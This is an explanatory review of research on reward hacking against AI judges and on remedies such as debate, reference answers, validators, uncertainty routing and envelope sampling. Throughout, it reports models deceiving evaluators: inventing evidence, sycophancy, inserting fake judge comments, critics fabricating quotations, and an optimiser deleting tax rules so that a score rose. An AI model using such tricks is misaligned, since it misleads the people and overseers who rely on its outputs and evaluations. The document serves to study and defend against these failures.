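*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether training for human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. People accepted more of the models' outputs after the training than before it, but the outputs were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.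 The models had learned to make wrong answers harder to detect, for example by selecting or inventing supporting evidence.

Those policies were trained for human approval, so human ratings are a less independent check on them than on Goel's and Liévin's, which were trained against judges. But a trick that works on one judge can also work on people, as it can on other judges. A plan full of impressive detail, for example, may persuade both judges and people.

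In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward derived from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in offline evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

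The case shows that a sycophantic model can pass both automated evaluations and a trial with real users. OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible but unproven, because the company changed several things at once and published no controlled comparison that isolates the effect of the user ratings.

Expert judgments also vary. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a study of decision support for hospital doctors, asked two groups of clinicians to correct rubrics that a model had written. The group working on spine cases changed the rubrics heavily, while the group working on obesity accepted almost every criterion. The two groups saw different cases, so the rubrics may simply have been better for obesity. But a developer who consulted only the obesity group would have concluded that the rubrics hardly needed human review.

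### Judge rewards in production training

Developers of large models use judges for tasks without answer keys. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, a large open model, describes training the model with rewards based on its own judgments. K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Moonshot also keeps training K2 as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there will carry over to subjective tasks.

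Some of the rubrics target known tricks by forbidding a response from opening with praise for the user or explaining why it is good. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous. Such reports show that developers find judge rewards useful enough to build into their main recipes, but readers can't tell from them how much of a model's quality comes from the judge, because the model also trains on many other rewards.

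### A judge that disagrees with the business

Recommendation systems provide an unusual check on a judge, because the company can compare the judge's scores with what customers do. In *S-GRec*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an advertisement recommender at Tencent with two rewards. One estimated the revenue from showing an advertisement, and the other came from a 4-billion-parameter judge that scored how well the advertisement suited the user's interests and situation. People had checked the judge's training labels.

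For each candidate, the team calculated one advantage from the commercial reward and another from the judge's reward. In the live system, the two had the same sign 49.8% of the time, about as often as unrelated signals would. On two public Amazon datasets, where the commercial stand-in was the next item a customer chose, they had the same sign 45.4% of the time.

The method of combining the rewards made a large difference. This table shows how often the customer's next item was among the top ten recommendations:

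| Training reward | Office products | Industrial products |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial stand-in only | 16.3% | 15.9% |
| Both rewards added together | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| Both advantages added together | 15.2% | 13.5% |
| Judge's advantage added only when the signs agree | 16.9% | 16.3% |

Adding advantages, which are already standardised, recovered most of the loss in the second row, so much of that collapse came from a difference in scale. The third row is still below the first, probably because the signals really disagree.

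In the last row, the judge can reinforce the commercial signal but never oppose it. If A is the commercial advantage and S is the judge's, then:

combined advantage = A + S · (smaller of |A| and |S|) / (larger of |A| and |S|), if the signs agree

combined advantage = A, if they don't

With A = 1, the result is 1.25 when S = 0.5, 2 when S = 2, and 1 when S = −0.5. The judge's approval can at most double the commercial advantage.

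Tencent tested the system on 5% of the advertising traffic in WeChat Channels, a video service. The value of sales was 1.19% higher than with the existing system, and users marked 2.02% fewer advertisements as disliked. This is good evidence that the new system was better for the business and annoyed users slightly less. But the trial compared two whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the judge's contribution. Sales are also only a proxy for what is good for the customer.

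### Prompts rewritten for a higher score

A developer can optimise a system against a judge without changing the model's weights, by having another model repeatedly rewrite the system's instructions and keeping the version that scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of doing this for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment.

In one compliance task, a system had to find faulty clauses and explain the faults, and a judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge favoured certain standard terms, so the optimiser rewrote the prompt to make every explanation begin with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding faults.

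Wahi also ran the process in reverse, rewriting a judge's prompt to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores. With the rewritten prompt, the judge matched the reference exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. These percentages correspond to 12 of the 15 tuning directories and 16 of the other 39 (41%).

Senior engineers had scored only the original 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the rest, so this isn't necessarily a drop in agreement with people. The judge may have overfitted to the tuning set, or the model's labels may have differed from those the engineers would have given. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

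Four rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric did not improve on the original. Asking for the reasoning before the score, without changing the rubric, raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This was the largest gain in the project, but it amounts to five more directories out of 54 in a single run.

Some of the worst failures came from other parts of the scoring process. In one run, the optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the program couldn't read, so the program assigned a default score of 3 to everything. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken prompt. In another run, a data error marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly reported the omission and lost points for it, so the optimiser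 deleted the tax rules from the system's prompt.

In a later comparison of weights, selection and prompts, Wahi explains why prompt changes need particular care. People can read a new instruction before approving it, which they can't do with a change to billions of weights. But a one-line edit can change behaviour greatly, and an edit to a shared prompt affects every later user. Limiting an edit's length therefore doesn't limit the change in behaviour the way a cap on samples does for best-of-n. The comparison includes no new language-model experiments, and its main example of prompt hacking is the same rise from 23.1% to 80.0%, so it isn't independent confirmation.

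The incidents are valuable because they happened during real work, to someone who was trying to improve the systems. They show that these failures occur but not how often, since Wahi recorded whatever turned up while pursuing other goals. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and every model came from one family, so the percentages may not apply to other systems.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

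Most judges have access only to what the policy gives them. A judge of *interface agents*, models that operate software by clicking and typing, can also inspect the software. Suppose the woman asks an agent to book an appointment for her father, and the agent stops at a page that reads "Thank you". A judge given only a record of the agent's actions may count this as a success, but one with access to the software can check the clinic's calendar for the appointment.

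*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes a system called ProRe in which one model decides what to check and another carries out the checks in the live software. According to the survey, this makes the rewards more accurate and the trained agents more successful. It should also make false claims less likely to earn a reward, because an agent can write that it has booked an appointment much more easily than it can make one appear in the calendar.

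Another method, SmartSnap, trains the agent itself to collect screenshots as evidence that it has finished the task. The judge then inspects a few relevant images instead of a long record, which takes less compute. But because the agent chooses the evidence, it might learn to pick screenshots that look convincing and leave out any that show a mistake.

Giving a judge access to the software helps only when the relevant facts are visible there. The judge can confirm from the calendar that the father has an appointment, but not that the agent should have sent him to an emergency department instead. Hu and colleagues also regard keeping these judges reliable as an open problem when a policy is trained against them for a long time.

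## Trials of remedies

Researchers have tried several ways of giving a judge better evidence, including access to live software. They have also tried consulting something more reliable than the judge, and correcting the judge's errors before the main training run. Simpler measures have had mixed results. Averaging several judges leaves their shared errors in place, KL penalties and judges that reason before deciding sometimes fail, and measuring exposure covers only flaws that a developer has already listed.

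Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. If they do, a remedy has to work even when the policy is more capable than its judge.

### A critic that argues against each answer

In August 2026, Kenton's team at Google DeepMind reported on *debate training*, in which a critic attacks each answer before the judge rules on it. Their task was competition-style mathematics, and each round had four steps:

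1. The generator reasons privately, then writes a solution that the others can see.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all of this and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

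Kenton and colleagues trained one policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both generator and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the policy for most of the training. The critic serves only to improve the reward, and when the model is in use they keep only the generator's first answer.

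They measured true utility with a hidden answer key:

| Reward in training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True labels | 77.3% |

The critic added 2.1 points, or 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and true labels. This modest gain comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true labels. The team estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

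Comparing peak accuracy understates the critic's practical benefit, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. After the peak, accuracy fell with the judge alone while the reward kept rising, but it stayed near its peak with a critic. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones also declined steadily with the judge alone but held for much longer with a critic.

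The policy trained with the judge alone learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy trained with a critic didn't learn to insert these comments, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

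Some of the delay in hacking may reflect slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. Slower learning is also the method's main drawback, since debate needs more steps to reach its peak. But it wouldn't obviously explain why debate's peak was higher.

### Why critiques needed a word limit

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew long, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed. If the critic wins whether or not the solution is correct, a correct solution gets no more reward than a wrong one, and the generator has nothing to learn from.

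The team therefore penalised critiques longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Peak accuracy was similar with all three limits. The critic still tried to sway the judge by other means, such as bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned a reward only when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. A tight limit can also rule out useful critiques, because a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will hack the judge unless something restrains them.

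Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. According to Kenton's team, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton's team point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind policy had harder problems and more room to improve.

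The two results conflict less than they seem to. Accuracy rose in both experiments, and both found that critics can learn to fool the judge. The results differ on whether a judge can stay reliable during debate training, and the experiments varied in too many ways to say why.

### Debate with an even weaker judge

Kenton's team also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning first and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then won mostly by making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply raised accuracy a lot, nearly to the level of the ordinary judge with a single critique. A reply made no difference with the ordinary judge.

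*When does debate help a weak judge?* found no benefit from replies to the critic. But the critic in that test could choose to agree with the solution, so it may have raised fewer unfounded objections for a reply to correct.

Another of the DeepMind tests suggests a limit to debate. The critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones when the team used true labels to reward it for classifying solutions, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A policy may therefore be able to recognise an error but not convince the judge of it.

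Simpler changes didn't help. Policies hacked the judge faster when it compared two solutions side by side, and asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. A frozen critic did no better than no critic, which suggests the critic has to train alongside the generator.

The team also prompted the generator to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy reached about the same peak as before. This is a mild test, because the misbehavior came only from a prompt. Kenton and colleagues note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try to win, and that models that were already misaligned could collude.

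### Judges with a reference answer

A reference answer also gives the judge evidence, without a second player who might mislead it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested reference answers on open-ended instructions, using 11 judges and five benchmarks. References from frontier models made less capable judges substantially more accurate, and references written by people also helped stronger judges.

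They then used references in training, in two stages. The model first learned to imitate the reference answers. It then wrote new answers, compared them with a reference at hand, and trained on its own preferences with DPO. These are the final scores:

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 73.1% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 74.1% |

The second stage improved on imitation alone, and the gain was larger with references than without them. The results were about as good as DPO with ArmoRM, a reward model of similar size trained on separate feedback. But *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* also reports that the imitation stage by itself beat DPO with ArmoRM. Much of the benefit may come from having good answers to copy, regardless of which model does the judging.

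AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are weak evidence of improvement because language models judge both benchmarks. On a later version of Arena-Hard, the policy trained by Liu and colleagues scored near the top by deceiving the judge. There is no sign of such deception here, but a model that imitates frontier models may also pick up a style that judges like. Human ratings would show how much of the gain is real.

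The method's main drawback is that it needs a good reference for every prompt. References also transfer some of their writer's ability to the judge, which helps only while the writer is better than the policy.

### One checkable fault at a time

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, also train a critic. It names one specific fault that it expects to find in an answer, and an outside tool, the *validator*, checks whether the fault is there, so the critic doesn't have to persuade a judge. If the fault is there, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

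One check can be enough because an answer is fully correct only if its worst part is correct. Suppose a biography gets 30 facts right and the birthplace wrong. If a critic picks out the birthplace, one check exposes the error, while checking every fact would take 31. This works only if the critic finds the error, so the critic trains along with the generator.

Wu's team tested the method on short biographies. The validator looked up the critic's chosen fact in Wikipedia, using a program called FactScore. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, where the score is the share of facts that were correct:

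| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Score | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic and validator | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic scored slightly higher than exhaustive checking while using less than a fifth as many checks. But FactScore also supplied the final scores, so any mistakes it makes would inflate both the reward and the measured gain.

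The results on programming are more independent, because separate benchmarks test the finished programs. The critic proposed test cases that it expected a program to fail. Training with the critic raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for training on a fixed set of tests. The critic's version used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

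On the biographies, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the method depended on both the validator's verdicts and the critic's training. When the verdicts were random, the score fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. When the critic was frozen, the score reached 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 with a trained critic, but partly because the policy wrote less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the policy with a trained critic gave 21.6.

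A purely judge-based reward has no validator. In the reply to the woman, a critic might pick out the claim that a bleed would show within an hour, and a validator could check the claim against a medical guideline. No such tool can check whether the reply is clear enough to make a worried person act. A language model could judge that instead, but it could be fooled like any other judge.

### A stronger judge for unfamiliar pairs

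A strong judge may be too expensive to use for every comparison. Xu and colleagues therefore used a fast reward model for most pairs of answers and consulted DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, when the reward model was uncertain.

A reward model can be uncertain for two reasons. The answers may be about equally good, and a stronger judge can't do much about that. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where a stronger judge is more likely to help. Xu's team measured only the second kind of uncertainty. The reward model represents each pair as a list of numbers, φ, from which they calculate:

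uncertainty = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

The matrix Σ depends on the training data and makes the second term small for familiar pairs and large for unfamiliar ones. The constant λ sets the weight of that term. If the uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides which answer is better or declares a tie.

They tested this on RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model can ignore style and notice small differences in content. As a control, they sent the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random:

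| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Time, uncertain pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending DeepSeek-R1 the most uncertain 44.1% of pairs captured about 70% of the possible gain in a little over half the time. Uncertain pairs took DeepSeek-R1 longer than random ones, so comparing the methods by number of calls exaggerates the advantage of choosing by uncertainty. That method reached 76.6% accuracy in 2,200 seconds, while random choice would have reached about 75% in the same time, judging by its shorter and longer runs.

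The effect on a trained policy was smaller. Xu's team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 20,000 prompts. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 24.5% to 28.1% with the reward model alone, and to 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 handled the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs. When a similar share of pairs was sent to DeepSeek-R1 at random, the score was 28.5%. A judge model produced these scores too, so they don't show whether the policy was hacking the reward.

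The method can also miss errors that the reward model makes with confidence. If the reward model confidently overrates a familiar kind of reply, such as a long list of disclaimers, pairs with such replies never reach the stronger judge.

### Choosing which outputs experts label

In October 2026, Dandapanthula and colleagues introduced *envelope sampling*, a method for choosing which outputs experts should label. They use the labels to correct the judge before the final training run.

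A developer could look for the rare errors that training makes common by training a temporary policy against the judge and labeling its outputs. But that policy may have stopped writing good outputs that the judge underrates, so the labeled set would lack them. Envelope sampling is meant to find both kinds of error.

This remedy assumes that neither true utility nor the corrected reward is very far from the judge's original score. M limits the typical size of the difference, and S limits its range. The developer must choose both limits and usually can't verify that the assumption holds.

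The method then asks how common each output could become if the judge were underrating it by as much as the limits allow. Let p be the output's probability under the temporary policy and β the price of KL divergence:

highest possible probability = p / [ p + (1 − p) · exp(−σ/β) ]

Here σ is the smaller of S and M/√(p(1 − p)). Suppose the temporary policy produces answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and exp(−σ/β) is 0.01. The highest possible probability is then 99.9% for A and 91.7% for B. Answers are sampled from the envelope in proportion to these probabilities, so B makes up 48% of the labelled answers instead of 10%.

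In practice, the procedure has five steps:

1. Train a temporary policy against the uncorrected judge.
2. Draw outputs from it, and keep each with a probability that is higher for less likely outputs.
3. Have experts label the outputs that remain.
4. Use the labels to correct the judge, for example by rewriting its rubric.
5. Train the original policy against the corrected judge.

The theoretical guarantee uses the bound that multiplies the judge's remaining error by a coverage factor. Of all the ways to choose which outputs to label, the envelope gives the smallest worst-case coverage factor. It therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss, but not necessarily the loss itself.

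The saving in labels can be large. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's outputs are worthless, and these fall into 50 equally common patterns. If each label corrects only its own pattern and optimisation is strong, finding them all with the envelope takes on the order of 50 × log 50 ≈ 200 labels. Labelling ordinary outputs takes about a hundred times as many.

#### Invented vital signs

In the first test, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors talking to patients, and a judge based on Qwen3-8B scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave full marks to one note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a pulse of 72 and other made-up figures, although the doctor had said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal.

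Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. The team compared notes chosen by the envelope with ordinary notes from the starting policy. They then trained the policy with DPO against each corrected judge, with three runs of each kind:

| Policy | Quality, from 0 to 1 | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.651 | 1.6% |
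| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 0.658 | 1.0% |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the policy hardly improved on the untrained model. The labels and quality scores also came from GPT-5.6 Terra instead of physicians, so this is another test that uses a stronger judge to measure quality.

#### Agreement with a mistaken user

In the second test, Qwen3.8-27B answered factual questions after a user had endorsed a wrong answer. The same model also judged the answers, using a prompt to reward agreement with the user. Each question had only two possible answers, so the team calculated the optimised policy exactly instead of training one.

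Optimising against the uncorrected judge raised the policy's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%.

Both tests support labelling what a judge-trained policy writes, but they offer little evidence for the envelope's special weighting, because labelling the temporary policy's ordinary outputs also worked. In the clinical test, the sampler kept about 80% of the temporary policy's notes, so the two methods were similar. The weighting did help in simulations where the judge overrated several rare patterns by different amounts.

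Envelope sampling also requires an extra training run, and with strong weighting it can discard a huge number of outputs for each one it keeps. Dandapanthula's team propose training a model to produce the envelope's outputs directly, but they have tested this only in small artificial settings.

### When the policy is more capable than the judge

These remedies get their better judgment from different places, which affects how they might cope with a stronger policy:

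| Remedy | Where better judgment comes from | Was the policy more capable than the judge in tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | The policy, acting as critic | Yes, after a little training |
| Reference-guided judging | A stronger model or a person | No, the policy judged itself |
| Critic with a validator | A source of facts or a running program | No language-model judge decided the reward |
| Uncertainty-based routing | A stronger judge | No |
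| Envelope sampling | Expert labels | No, the main tests used a larger judge or the same model |

Routing is the remedy least suited to a policy that becomes stronger than its judges, because it needs a judge stronger than the policy. Reference answers have a similar limit, although people with enough time can sometimes write a better answer than any model.

A validator is probably the most dependable option for claims that a tool can check, though it doesn't help with the rest of an answer. It doesn't become easier to fool just because the policy improves. A Wikipedia lookup, for example, returns the same birthplace however capable the policy is, and the critic can improve along with the generator.

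Envelope sampling can work with a weak judge as long as the experts can still recognise a bad output. A more capable policy may also find errors that the temporary policy missed. The sycophancy test provides no evidence on whether the method works with a weak judge, because its judge rewarded wrong answers under instruction rather than through failure to recognise them.

Debate is the only one of these remedies that has been tested directly. Its critic gets better as the policy does, and Kenton's team cite a study that found debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But a more capable critic may also be better at misleading the judge, as the bluffs against the handicapped judge suggest. The DeepMind test also covered only mathematics, where a critic can point to a wrong step. Kenton's team warn that on subjective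 tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one.
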